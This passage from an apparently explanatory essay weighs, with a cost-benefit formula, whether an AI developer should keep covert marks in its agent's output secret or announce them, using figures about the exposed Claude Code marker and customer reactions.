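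All the terms need a common unit, such as money. In the earlier invented example, a hidden mark catches 210 more operators in three months than an announced one. If catching each of them prevents $10,000 of harm, *H* is $2.1 million. If announcing the mark would have driven away 500 customers who each pay $1,200 a year, *A* is $600,000 over a year. With a 90 per cent chance of exposure, secrecy is then the better choice only if exposure would cost less than $3 million, which is what 2,500 such customers pay in a year.

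Real developers have published almost none of these figures.

| Term | What is known | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| *H*, harm prevented | No figures for any covert mark in an AI agent | Accounts flagged, how many proved abusive, and how many it would have caught anyway |
| *p*, chance of exposure | Outsiders found the Claude Code marker after about three months. Printer dots escaped wide notice for about 20 years | A list of covert marks it has retired, including those nobody found |
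| *L*, trust lost on exposure | Angry posts, Alibaba's ban and a Chinese government warning, but no count of lost customers | Weekly cancellations before and after exposure, for each product |
| *A*, trust lost by announcing | Dozens of posts, four interviews and Anthropic's statement that cancellations had not risen overall | The same figures for the weeks around the announcement, with customers' reasons |

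The record on *p* is biased because the public knows only about marks that somebody has exposed. *L* probably also varies with the payload. How people reacted to a three-bit signal that affected few customers is a poor guide to how they would react if they found their account numbers in everything an agent had written for them.

Developers may weigh the formula's terms differently from everyone else. They get most of the benefit when a mark catches a distiller, but catching an extortionist mainly helps the victims, while the developer still loses subscriptions. Users who object to secret marking in principle would also count a harm that the formula leaves out, since they believe the company has wronged them even if nobody ever finds the mark.

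Anthropic is in a good position to estimate *A*. It marked its older models last, so for some months its customers could choose between marked and unmarked text. Anthropic could compare cancellations among customers who mainly used marked models with those among customers who mainly used unmarked ones, and check whether cancellations changed when an older model gained the mark. But customers chose their own models, so those who minded the mark most may already have moved to an unmarked one.
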